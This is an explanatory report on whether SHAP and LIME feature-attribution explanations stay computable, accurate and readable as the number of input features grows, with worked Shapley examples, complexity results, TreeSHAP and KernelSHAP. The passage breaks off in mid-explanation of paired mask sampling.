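# Do SHAP and LIME explanations remain usable as the number of input features grows?

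## What do SHAP and LIME compute, and what counts as a feature?

SHAP and LIME are methods for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. They divide one input, such as a patient's record, a photograph or an email, into parts and assign each part a number for how much it pushed the output up or down. *From XAI to Stories* (2026) describes them as the two most widely adopted methods for explaining a model after its training. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which is based on Lloyd Shapley's rule from the early 1950s for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game. A model-agnostic method needs no access to the model's inner workings. It changes the input,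 runs the model again and records the output. LIME always works this way, as does the general form of SHAP, but some versions of SHAP use the structure of a particular kind of model.

An attribution is the number that an explanation gives to one part of the input for one prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts flu for a patient. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, each with a weight, and a doctor can compare this short list with medical knowledge. The list applies only to this patient, and another patient with the same prediction may get quite different attributions. It also describes the model, not the disease. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn against reading attributions as causal effects, which requires assumptions about the data that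 researchers rarely state.

The same 2016 paper also describes a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It classified 94% of the test posts correctly, but the LIME explanation of one post showed that the prediction relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class.

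Ribeiro and colleagues also tested explanations on people. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 pictures in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. They then showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw which image patches drove the predictions, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The shift is large, but the explanations may not account for all of it, because the same students answered both times and there was no comparison group that looked again without explanations.

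### Features and units

In this literature, "feature" can mean either a variable that the model takes as input or a piece of the input that the explanation scores. We can't say clearly what happens as the number of features grows without separating the two. This report calls the first a feature, such as a table column, a pixel or a text token, and the second a unit. D is the number of features, and n is the number of units. For a table with ten columns, D and n are usually both 10. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, D is 50,176, but an explanation may score fifty patches, making n 50.

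Ribeiro and colleagues built this distinction into LIME from the start. They write d for the size of the original input and d′ for the size of its interpretable representation, a list of ones and zeros that records which units are present. They did this because a model's own variables may mean nothing to a person. Many text classifiers work on word embeddings, long lists of numbers that stand for words, and nobody can interpret an attribution for the 87th number in such a list. So LIME scores words in text and super-pixels (connected patches of similar pixels) in images.

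The user therefore decides what counts as a unit, often by keeping the default setting. According to the LIME library's documentation, the default for text treats all occurrences of a word as one unit, so n is the number of different words in the document and does not depend directly on its length. A user whose classifier depends on word order can switch to one unit per position. For tables, the library by default groups the values in each numerical column into quartiles, so a unit is a statement such as "age lies between 40 and 55" instead of the age itself.

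SHAP also lets the user choose what counts as a feature. Lundberg and Lee define their explanation over M "simplified inputs", which may be single features or groups of them. LIME can score single features too. In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, Lundberg and Lee altered LIME so that every pixel was its own unit, and ran both methods with 50,000 masked samples for each explanation. People usually use SHAP to score raw features and LIME to score image patches and words, but either method can be used with a large or small n.

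A small n, however, limits what an explanation can show, because the explanation can only describe the input in terms of its units. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone runs through the whole picture, so a list of present or absent patches can't capture it.

### Masks, baselines and the value function

Both methods find out what a unit contributes by removing it and running the model again. Most models cannot accept an input with missing parts, so the methods replace the unit with a baseline, such as the average value for a column in a table, grey for an image patch, or silence for a stretch of sound. A mask specifies which units to keep and which to replace with the baseline. With n units there are 2ⁿ possible masks, from the empty mask, which keeps none of them, to the full mask, which keeps all of them.

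Let S be the set of units that a mask keeps, and let the value function v(S) be the model's output on the resulting input. The general forms of SHAP and LIME use no other information about the model, and for a fixed choice of units and baseline, both methods summarise v. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 explanation methods fit this description and differ in how they remove features, which model behaviour they explain and how they summarise the results.

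A model call is one run of the model on one masked input, and these calls make up most of the computation. With a single fixed baseline, computing one value v(S) takes one call. Some versions instead fill in the masked features with values from many training examples and average the outputs, so using 100 examples takes 100 calls per mask. The choice of baseline can also change the attributions.

A small example makes the rest concrete. Suppose an input has three units, A, B and C. It may help to think of them as the words "smoke", "kitchen" and "Tuesday" in a message that a model rates for urgency. Let each letter equal 1 when the mask keeps the unit and 0 when it does not, and let the model's output be

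v = 4A + 2B + 4AB

A alone raises the output by 4 and B alone by 2. When both are present there is an additional 4 that neither produces alone, which is an interaction. C has no effect at all. Three units allow eight masks:

| Units kept | v |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 4 |
| B | 2 |
| C | 0 |
| A, B | 10 |
| A, C | 4 |
| B, C | 2 |
| A, B, C | 10 |

The full input scores 10 and the baseline scores 0. Adding A to an empty input raises the output by 4, but adding it when B is already there raises the output by 8. Both figures are correct measures of A's contribution, so an explanation that gives one number per unit needs a way to combine them.

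### The Shapley value

Shapley's solution is to average over every order in which the units could arrive. Start from the empty mask, add the units one at a time, and credit each with the change that occurs when it joins. Three units can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 8 | 2 | 0 |
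| B, C, A | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 0 |

The Shapley values are 6 for A, 4 for B and 0 for C. In general, with φᵢ for the attribution of unit i, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of units in S. The right-hand bracket is the change that i makes when it joins S. The fraction in factorials is the share of all arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For A in the example, the empty set and the set {B, C} each have weight 1/3, while {B} and {C} each have weight 1/6. The sum is 4/3 + 8/3 + 8/6 + 4/6, which again comes to 6.

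The advantage of this average over others is that it is the only rule that satisfies four properties together, which Covert and colleagues describe in game-theoretic terms. Efficiency means that the attributions add up to the output on the full input minus the output on the empty one. Symmetry means that two units that make the same difference to every set receive the same attribution. The dummy property means that a unit that never makes a difference receives zero. Additivity means that if the value function is a sum of two others, each unit's attribution is the sum of its attributions under the two.

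These properties are enough to solve the example without listing any orders. Additivity means the terms 4A, 2B and 4AB can be treated separately. B and C are dummies in 4A, so A gets all 4. Likewise, B gets all 2 from 2B. A and B play identical roles in 4AB, so by symmetry and efficiency they get 2 each. The totals are 4 + 2 = 6 for A and 2 + 2 = 4 for B.

Lundberg and Lee derive the same values from a slightly different list of properties: local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy is another name for efficiency, which requires the baseline output plus all the attributions to equal the model's output on the input. Missingness requires a unit absent from the original input to get an attribution of zero. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a unit's effect is at least as large as before in every combination, the unit's attribution does not fall. Lundberg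 and Lee prove that, for a given way of turning the input into units and masks, the Shapley values are the only additive explanation that satisfies all three properties. An additive explanation is the sum of a starting value and one number for each unit present.

Lundberg and Lee tested whether people would share out credit in this way. They described to 30 people a sickness score based on fever and cough, which is 5 when a patient has only one of the two symptoms, 2 when the patient has both and 0 otherwise. They then asked how much each symptom contributes to a score of 2. They told 52 other people a story about three men who answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together won $5, a prize set by the best score among them. The Shapley values are 1 for each symptom, and $3, $2 and $0 for the men. The most common human answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or with DeepLIFT,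 a method for neural networks which they also tested on the second story. This is fair evidence that the rule matches intuition in games with two or three players, but it doesn't show whether the same is true with ten thousand.

### How LIME works

LIME approaches the same value function as a problem of curve fitting. It looks for a simple model, the surrogate, whose outputs resemble those of the original model on inputs close to the one in question, and it presents the surrogate as the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues write the aim as

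ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, x is the input, and G is a family of simple models, such as short decision trees or linear formulas. L measures how badly the surrogate g imitates f near x, πₓ measures nearness to x, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity. The formula balances imitation against complexity because a surrogate with more terms can usually imitate f better but takes longer to read.

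In the version that nearly everyone uses, g is a linear formula with an intercept and one weight per unit, and the weights serve as the attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Translate the input into its interpretable representation, a list of n ones, one for each unit present.
2. Draw N random masks. For each, choose at random how many units to keep, and then which ones.
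3. Convert each mask back into an input the model can process, with words deleted or patches greyed out, and run the model on it.
4. Give each masked sample a proximity weight, exp(−distance²/σ²), so that samples resembling the original count for more. The distance is cosine distance for text and ordinary Euclidean distance for images, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
5. Select at most K units with Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights and thereby forces many of them to exactly zero.
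6. Fit the weights of the selected units by least squares, that is, choose the values that minimise the sum over samples of proximity × (model output − surrogate output)².

The objective enforces the limit K through Ω, which is zero for a surrogate with at most K non-zero weights and infinite otherwise. Finding the best K units directly is intractable, so the procedure first selects the units and then fits their weights.

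According to its documentation, the LIME library now departs from this recipe in some details. It fits its surrogate by ridge regression, which shrinks the weights without forcing them to zero, and Lasso selection is optional. If the user requests six units or fewer, the library adds them one by one; above six, it fits all units once and keeps those with the largest weights. The defaults also depend on the data, so "running LIME" can mean rather different procedures for different kinds of data. For text and tables, the library reports 10 units from 5,000 samples. For images, it draws 1,000 samples and sets the limit at 100,000 units, which is in effect no limit, though its display function highlights only five patches by default.

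### What local accuracy adds

The three-unit example is small enough to work through a simplified LIME by hand. This version uses all eight masks instead of a random sample, counts them equally, and drops the limit on the number of units. Covert and colleagues prove that each least-squares weight then equals the average output over the masks that keep the unit minus the average over the masks that remove it, which game theorists call the Banzhaf value. The weight is 7 − 1 = 6 for A, 6 − 2 = 4 for B, and 0 for C. The intercept is the average of all eight outputs minus half the sum of the weights, or 4 − 5 = −1.

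So the weights coincide with the Shapley values. (This is a feature of the example, which has no interaction among more than two units; for the model v = 12ABC the Shapley values are 4 each and the Banzhaf values 3 each.) The intercept is another matter. The fitted formula is −1 + 6A + 4B, and on the full input, the very input it is meant to explain, it gives 9 where the model gives 10. The Shapley values, added to the baseline output of 0, give exactly 10. Since C changes nothing, four rows are enough to compare the two:

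| Units kept, with or without C | Model | Equally weighted fit | Baseline plus Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither A nor B | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| A | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| A and B | 10 | 9 | 10 |

Local accuracy guarantees that the last column agrees with the model in the bottom row. A user can therefore read the explanation as a full breakdown of the prediction, which is 10 points above the baseline, with 6 from A and 4 from B. The equally weighted fit does not support this reading. Its weights do add up to 10 here, but its starting point is −1, an output that the model never produced. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) criticizes LIME because its results do not sum to the difference between prediction and baseline and are hard to check for completeness. The same work describes LIME explanations as "not additive", which is loosely worded. A linear surrogate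 is additive by construction, and Lundberg and Lee class LIME as an additive method, but LIME does not guarantee that the total equals that difference.

But the table also shows that the Shapley values, which meet the guarantee, fit the model less closely overall. The equally weighted fit is off by 1 in every row, for a mean squared error of 1. The Shapley values are exact in two rows and off by 2 in the others, for a mean squared error of 2. R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that a formula accounts for, is 0.93 over the eight masks for the equally weighted fit and 0.86 for the Shapley values. The term "local accuracy" can therefore mislead, because it covers only the full input and, through the starting value, the empty one. It doesn't cover the partly masked inputs in between, where Ribeiro and colleagues wanted their surrogate to be faithful.

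A weighted fit can be forced to give feature values that add up to the correct total, which is called the efficiency property. Covert and colleagues show that a fit has this property only if the empty and full masks carry infinite weight, so that the fitted formula must pass through both points exactly. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) writes these two requirements as constraints on the regression that KernelSHAP, the general-purpose SHAP estimator, uses to approximate Shapley values. Because the constraints guarantee the total, a correct total is weak evidence that the individual values are right. An estimator that returned 9 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C would give the same total as the true values of 6, 4 and 0.

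LIME's result also depends on its proximity weights. If the fit uses only the full input and the masks that remove a single unit, the coefficients are 8 for A and 6 for B, with an intercept of −4. If it uses only the empty mask and the masks that keep a single unit, they are 4 and 2, with an intercept of 0. LIME gives more weight to masks close to the full input, and the more strongly it does so, the closer the coefficients come to 8 and 6. Covert and colleagues point out that an arbitrary choice of weights can also violate the dummy property, so C might receive a non-zero attribution although the model ignores it. Each of these results is correct for a slightly different question about v.

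The limit K also affects the explanation. With K = 1, the procedure keeps only A, and an equally weighted fit gives the formula 1 + 6A. This formula yields 7 instead of 10 on the full input, and the explanation omits B, which has a Shapley value of 4. Nobody would choose K = 1 with three units, but a user who sets K = 10 with a thousand units makes a similar choice on a much larger scale.

### Five tests of "usable"

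With three units, eight model calls cover every combination, and the explanation is easy to read. As the number of units grows, an explanation can fail in several ways, and it can fail in one without failing in the others. It is therefore better to split "usable" into five tests: an explanation should be practical to compute, accurate, stable, meaningful and readable.

The time needed for an explanation depends on the number of model calls and how long each one takes. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that explaining a random forest of 1,000 decision trees with 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took around ten minutes. Hardware has improved since, but the contrast still shows how much the running time depends on the model. The number of units n governs how many masks a method needs, whereas D affects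 the running time mainly through the length of each call. Dividing a photograph into fifty patches lowers n, but each model call takes just as long.

Accuracy can mean either low estimation error or faithfulness. An estimate has low error if it is close to the quantity being estimated, such as the exact Shapley value. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it predicts the model's output on new masked inputs. The exact Shapley values in the example have no estimation error, but they still miss the model's output by 2 on half the masks. A related test is whether a method finds the features a model really uses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most ten features for any one input, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average. This is a good result, but the conditions were favorable because the explanations could also list ten features.

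An explanation is stable if repeated runs on the same input give the same answer. The hand calculations above are stable because they use every mask. A method that samples masks at random can produce different numbers on each run, and possibly a different list of top units. Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable, but it doesn't show that another seed would give the same result. A stable method can also return the same wrong answer every time.

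Whether an attribution is meaningful depends on the value function. Even a perfectly computed attribution describes how the model responds to inputs with pieces missing, which may be unlike anything in its training data. The attribution also depends on a baseline and a rule for combining effects, and different rules can give different results. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. More computing power would not remove this kind of disagreement, because each method may be correctly estimating a different quantity.

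Ribeiro and colleagues observed that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, users can't be expected to understand why the model made it, even if they can inspect every weight. They limited the explanation to K features and suggested adapting K to what the user can handle. But when an input has thousands of units that each matter a little, this limit makes the list readable by leaving out most of what produced the output.

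## When can Shapley values be computed exactly?

The Shapley formula uses the model's output on every mask, and each extra unit doubles the number of masks. If each mask needs one model call and a call takes a millisecond, the total time grows as follows:

| Units | Masks | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | about 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 12 days |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 35 years |
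| 50 | about 1 quadrillion | 36,000 years |

A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more units in the same time. If every pixel of a 224 by 224 photograph is a unit, there are 50,176 units, and the number of masks has 15,105 digits. The number of steps still grows exponentially when the problem is written as a regression. Lundberg and Lee estimate that solving their SHAP regression over all masks takes roughly 2ⁿ + n³ steps.

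Small models can take less than a millisecond per call, because a graphics processor handles many masked inputs at once. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) timed the SHAP library's exact method, an optimised enumeration of all masks, on small neural networks for tabular data. They filled in removed columns from 100 background rows. The method took 4 and 9 seconds on the two smallest tables, the larger of which had about a million masks. On every bigger table, it ran out of memory on a 48-gigabyte card. Brute force was therefore practical only up to about 20 columns in this test.

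### Could a cleverer method avoid the count?

A method that can only run the model must run it on every mask, meaning every choice of which features to keep, to compute Shapley values exactly. Each mask's output has a nonzero weight in the formula for a feature's Shapley value, so if one output is missing, the value could still be anything. An exact shortcut therefore has to use knowledge of the model itself, such as the weights of a regression or the splits of a tree.

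Complexity theorists ask whether such a shortcut runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. For many models they have strong reasons to doubt it, usually because the problem is #P-hard ("sharp-P-hard"). Deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, for example, is a problem in the class NP, because a proposed split is easy to check. Counting these splits is a problem in the class #P, and it is at least as hard, since the count also reveals whether any split exists. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in #P. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most theorists believe that none exists.

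*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) proves that computing the Shapley values of any model is as hard as computing its expected output, apart from a polynomial amount of extra work. The proof assumes that the features are independent, that each takes finitely many values, and that v(S) is the model's expected output given the features in S.

For one half of the proof, the Shapley values add up to the model's output minus its expected output, so subtracting their sum from the output gives the expected output. The other half reduces a sum over 2ⁿ masks to n totals, where n is the number of units. A mask's weight in the Shapley formula depends only on how many units it keeps, so the formula needs only the total of a unit's effects over the masks of each size. In the earlier example v = 4A + 2B + 4AB, A's effects total 4, 12 and 8 over the masks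 that keep none, one and both of the other units, and these totals give its Shapley value of 6. Van den Broeck and colleagues recover the totals by computing the model's expected output under a series of altered feature probabilities and then solving a system of linear equations.

The difficulty therefore lies in computing the expected output, which is an average over exponentially many inputs. For a linear regression, this average is simply the model's output when every feature is set to its mean. For a decision tree, it is the sum of the leaf values, each multiplied by the probability of reaching that leaf. Logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to produce a probability, is surprisingly harder. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing its expected output is #P-hard even when each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability.

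Their proof starts from the problem of counting equal splits. If the weights are very large, the logistic curve is almost a step, so the output is close to 1 when the weighted sum passes a threshold and close to 0 otherwise. The average output then gives the number of subsets of the weights whose sum is above the threshold. Two such averages, with thresholds just below and just above half the total, give the number of equal splits. The hardness result also applies to neural networks with S-shaped (sigmoid) units, because a single such unit is a logistic regression.

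This theorem concerns the probability that a logistic regression outputs. The log-odds, the weighted sum that the model converts into that probability, is linear in the features, so its Shapley values are easy to compute when the features are independent. The same trained model can therefore be easy or hard to explain exactly, depending on which output the user chooses.

Without independence, exact Shapley values are hard to compute even for trivial models. Van den Broeck and colleagues consider a model that returns one of its input features, under a naive Bayes distribution, in which one feature influences all the others and these are otherwise independent. Deciding whether a Shapley value exceeds a given threshold is then NP-hard. They also consider the empirical distribution, which treats the data set as the full range of possibilities, so that v(S) averages the model's output over the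 rows that match the input on every feature in S. Exact SHAP is #P-hard here, again even for models that return a single feature. Computing the expected output takes only one pass over the data, so it is no longer equivalent to computing SHAP values. The matching rows change from mask to mask, and there are still 2ⁿ masks.

### Is a close approximation easier?

In *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) study when exact computation is tractable in a simpler setting, where the features are independent and the classifier answers yes or no. They represent classifiers as circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates and give a polynomial-time algorithm for circuits that are decomposable and deterministic. A circuit is decomposable if the inputs to each AND gate depend on separate features, so their probabilities can be multiplied. It is deterministic if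 the inputs to an OR gate are never true together, so their probabilities can be added. Decision trees with yes/no questions can be written in this form. If either property is missing, the problem is #P-hard in general. The main results assume yes/no features, but the paper extends the algorithm to features with more values.

A rule such as "(fever and cough) or (cough and rash)" is decomposable but not deterministic, because a patient may have all three symptoms. For rules of this form, Arenas and colleagues also rule out a polynomial-time randomised algorithm that comes within any chosen percentage of the true Shapley value with high probability. The result rests on widely believed complexity assumptions and holds even if each bracket contains at most two symptoms and no negations. Under similar assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can always determine which of two features has the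 larger Shapley value.

This is a serious limit for anyone who wants a guaranteed ranking. It is less serious for everyday estimates, because keeping the error within a fixed percentage of the true value is a very strict requirement when that value is close to zero. Sampling can still reduce the absolute error, and the next section examines how many model calls that takes.

### The answer depends on how features are removed

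Van den Broeck and colleagues analysed conditional SHAP, in which the values that replace the removed features must be consistent with the features that remain. Much of the software instead computes baseline SHAP, which uses one fixed replacement, or interventional SHAP, which draws replacements from the data without regard to the features that remain. Interventional and conditional SHAP are the same when the features are independent, but usually differ otherwise.

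Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) compared the three variants in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. The table shows some of their results, where "hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists under standard complexity assumptions.

| Model | Baseline | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, single trees, sums of trees | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial for independent features, hard for the empirical distribution |
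| Trees that vote on a class | hard | hard | hard |
| Neural networks with sigmoid units | hard | hard | hard |

Marzouk and colleagues prove the polynomial-time results for baseline and interventional SHAP for data from hidden Markov models. This broad family includes distributions with independent features and the empirical distribution, so the results do not require features to be independent.

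Exact Shapley values are tractable for a model that sums the outputs of its trees, but not for one that takes a majority vote. Marzouk and colleagues show this by starting with a logical formula made of m conditions that must all hold. For each condition they build a tree that votes yes if the condition holds and an extra switch is on, and they add m − 1 trees that always vote no. "Yes" then wins the majority only if the switch is on and all m conditions hold. The switch receives a positive attribution exactly when some combination of inputs satisfies the whole formula, and deciding whether such a combination exists is NP-complete. A sum of trees has no majority threshold, so an algorithm can explain each tree separately and add the results. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) reports a similar split for models that add up one curve per feature. Exact SHAP takes polynomial time when these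 models predict a number, under mild conditions on the inputs, but is intractable when they predict a class.

These hardness results all concern the worst case in a class of models, so some models in the class may be easier to explain. Boetius and colleagues use an algorithm that can take advantage of this. It divides the masks into groups by fixing some units as kept or removed, then computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on the network's output over each group at once. It stops dividing a group when the two limits are equal. For a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, they divided one image into 64 squares, set removed squares to zero, and computed exact Shapley values in 34 seconds. Trying all 2⁶⁴ masks at a millisecond each would take over 500 million years.

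The method succeeded because the output happened to stay constant over large groups of masks. On tabular data, it computed exact values for up to 2²⁵ masks within a ten-minute limit. It could not produce even tight bounds for three data sets with fewer than 60 features. The method extends exact computation for small networks but doesn't make it routine for large ones.

### Linear models

The simplest exception is a linear model, f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Lundberg and Lee give its Shapley values, under the assumption of independent features, as

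φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − the average of feature i)

In a linear model, adding a feature replaces its average with its actual value, which changes the output by the feature's coefficient times the difference between the two. This change is the same whichever features were added before, so it equals the Shapley value without any averaging over orderings. If a model adds €3,000 to a flat's price for each square metre, and the flat has 80 square metres against an average of 65, floor area's Shapley value is €45,000. A model with ten thousand features requires ten thousand such multiplications.

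When features are correlated, the formula still holds for interventional SHAP, which ignores the correlation, but not for conditional SHAP. In conditional SHAP, knowing the floor area also changes the expected number of rooms, so the effect of floor area depends on whether the number of rooms is already known.

Some non-linear functions also have faster exact methods. Lundberg and Lee describe one for a model that returns the largest of its n inputs, which takes about n² steps after sorting. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists exact algorithms for several other families, including Gaussian processes and some graph neural networks. It notes that exact computation is generally feasible only if the model has a structure that an algorithm can exploit.

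### Why a tree makes the sum short

Trees are the most important exception in practice, because boosted trees and random forests are standard models for tabular data. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which reduces the running time from the order of T × L × 2ⁿ to T × L × H². Here n is the number of features, T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of leaves in a tree, and H is the greatest depth (the number of splits on the longest path). The new expression does not include n, although the program still needs memory to store one result per feature.

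One of their examples is a small decision tree for disease risk. It splits on fever and then on cough, and it returns 80 if the patient has both and 0 otherwise. A quarter of the training patients reach each of its four leaves, so the average output is 20. The output for a patient with both symptoms is therefore 60 above the average.

A tree's output is the sum of its leaves' contributions, where each leaf contributes its value if the input reaches it and zero otherwise. Because Shapley values are additive, an algorithm can treat each leaf as a separate model and add up their Shapley values. Only the leaf with the value 80 matters here.

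The path to that leaf tests only fever and cough. If the table had a thousand more columns, none of them could affect this leaf, so by the dummy property the leaf would add zero to each of their Shapley values. That leaves four masks to consider instead of 2¹⁰⁰².

When a feature is missing, this version of TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way. With both symptoms unknown, the leaf contributes 80 × ½ × ½ = 20. Knowing either fever or cough removes one factor of ½, which raises the contribution to 40, and knowing both raises it to 80. Fever therefore adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, an average of 30. Cough also receives 30, and adding both values to the initial 20 gives 80.

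A path with 30 different features would still have about a billion masks, so one more step is necessary. Each known feature multiplies the leaf's contribution by a fixed factor, which is 2 for both symptoms here and 0 for any feature on which the input would leave the path. The totals for each mask size then come from multiplying out a product:

20 × (1 + 2y) × (1 + 2y) = 20 + 80y + 80y²

The coefficients are the totals over the masks that keep no symptom, one symptom and both symptoms. As in the proof by Van den Broeck and colleagues, the Shapley weights depend only on how many features a mask keeps, so the formula can be computed from these totals alone. Multiplying in one factor at a time takes on the order of H² steps, or about 900 for a path with 30 features. TreeSHAP does an equivalent calculation as it moves down the tree.

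Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from an ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds. The running time is polynomial in the size of the trees, but trees can be large. In a benchmark from *QuadraSHAP* (2026), TreeSHAP took between 27 milliseconds and 1.7 seconds per text on five text classifiers with 24,000 to 181,000 leaves and depths of up to 100.

Very deep trees also cause rounding errors. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, found that TreeSHAP's attributions no longer add up properly in trees deeper than 32 levels. Their alternative computes a feature's average effect when each of the other features is kept with probability p, then averages over all p from 0 to 1. In the example, fever's effect is 20 + 20p, which averages to 30. Eight fixed values of p were enough to reach the limit of ordinary machine precision, even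 in very deep trees.

Shapley values are exact only with respect to a particular value function. As Sarpong and Commey note, TreeSHAP offers two, the path-dependent one in the example and the interventional one. Neither gives conditional SHAP values for the data, which are #P-hard to compute even for trees, by the theorem on empirical distributions. Path-dependent values depend on how a tree arranges its splits as well as on what it predicts. Filom, in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, presents two trees that compute the same function but receive different feature rankings from path-dependent TreeSHAP. Interventional values avoid this problem but require extra computation that grows with the background data.

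The guarantee also covers only the sum of the trees' outputs, which for a boosted yes/no classifier is normally the log-odds. Converting that sum to a probability brings back the problem with logistic regression, because trees with a single split can add up to any weighted sum of yes/no features.

Within these limits, Shapley values can be computed exactly even for a large number of columns. Wettenstein and colleagues explained a 10,000-tree model's predictions for 1,000 clothing images of 784 pixels each. The standard TreeSHAP code took 52 seconds and theirs took 5.6 seconds on the same processor. A person reading one attribution per second would need 13 minutes for a single image. With trees of the same size and depth, TreeSHAP takes hardly longer on a table with 5,000 columns than on one with 50, but the reader may get up to 5,000 numbers per prediction. Fast, exact computation can therefore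 still produce explanations that are too long to read.

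## How many model calls does a good estimate need?

Most large neural networks lack a structure that lets users compute exact Shapley values quickly, so users estimate them from a sample of masks. More model calls give a better estimate. Whether this is practical for a large input depends on how many calls a given accuracy requires and how fast that number grows with n, the number of units.

### Permutation sampling

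The simplest estimator follows the definition of the Shapley value, but averages each unit's credit over a random sample of the orders in which units can be added instead of all of them.

In the earlier example, v = 4A + 2B + 4AB, A's contribution is 4 when it is added before B and 8 when it is added after. The two orders are equally likely, so the average over M random orders is typically off by about 2/√M. The error is around 1 after 4 orders, 0.2 after 100 and 0.02 after 10,000, so each extra decimal place of accuracy takes 100 times as many orders.

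The number of orders needed depends on how much a unit's effect varies with the units that arrived earlier, not directly on n. If a model adds up the effects of its units, one order gives the exact answer for an input of any size. But the number of calls per order grows with n. The empty and full inputs are the same in every order, so each new order takes n − 1 calls. A hundred orders take 900 calls with 10 units and about 5 million with the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph. At a millisecond per call, explaining the photograph takes 84 minutes.

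Permutation sampling also gets little information from each call. A call in the middle of an order helps estimate the credits of only two pixels, the one just added and the next one to be added, and not those of the other 50,174.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP uses every call for all the units at once. It relies on the fact that the Shapley values are the solution to a regression problem, which is to choose the attributions φᵢ that minimise

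Σ w(|S|) × [ v(S) − v(empty) − (sum of φᵢ over the units in S) ]²

The outer sum runs over every mask S except the empty and the full one, and the attributions must add up to v(full) − v(empty). The weight of a mask that keeps s of the n units is

w(s) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of masks of that size. Lundberg and Lee prove that the solution equals the Shapley values. While preparing their paper, they discovered that econometricians had already published an equivalent result.

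The regression uses LIME's procedure with different settings. It doesn't limit the number of units in the explanation, and it gives the most weight to masks that keep almost none or almost all of the units, whereas LIME favours masks close to the full input. With ten units, a mask that keeps one or nine of them gets 70 times the weight of a mask that keeps five.

With three units, all six masks between empty and full have the same weight, and the squared errors for the Shapley values of 6, 4 and 0 add up to 16. Any other split of the 10 points gives a larger total, such as 20 when A and B get 5 each.

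KernelSHAP solves this regression on a random sample of masks. Each sampled mask supplies a rough equation that involves every unit. The mask that keeps A and C has an output of 4, so the attributions of A and C should add up to about 4. Since all three attributions must add up to 10, this suggests about 6 for B. B's true attribution is 4, so a single equation can be far off, but the regression balances many of them. Lundberg and Lee found that estimating the attributions jointly takes fewer model calls to reach similar accuracy than sampling for each unit separately.

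The regression needs at least n − 1 masks to have a unique solution, because it has n unknown attributions whose total is fixed. For the photograph, that means at least 50,175 masks. With fewer, the result depends on how the software chooses among the possible solutions, for example by preferring attributions of zero.

### Why opposite masks belong together

KernelSHAP becomes much more accurate if, whenever it samples a mask, it also runs the opposite mask, which keeps exactly the units the first one removes. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) found that this pairing reduced the squared error of their own estimator by a factor of roughly four or more in every setting of their main experiment. The KernelSHAP code in the SHAP library also samples in pairs.

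Researchers used pairing for years without a general explanation of why it works. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, supply one by splitting the value function into two parts. The even part of v is the average output of a mask and its opposite, so it is the same for both. The odd part is half the difference between the two outputs, so it changes sign when the mask is swapped for its opposite. In the three-unit example, the parts are as follows:

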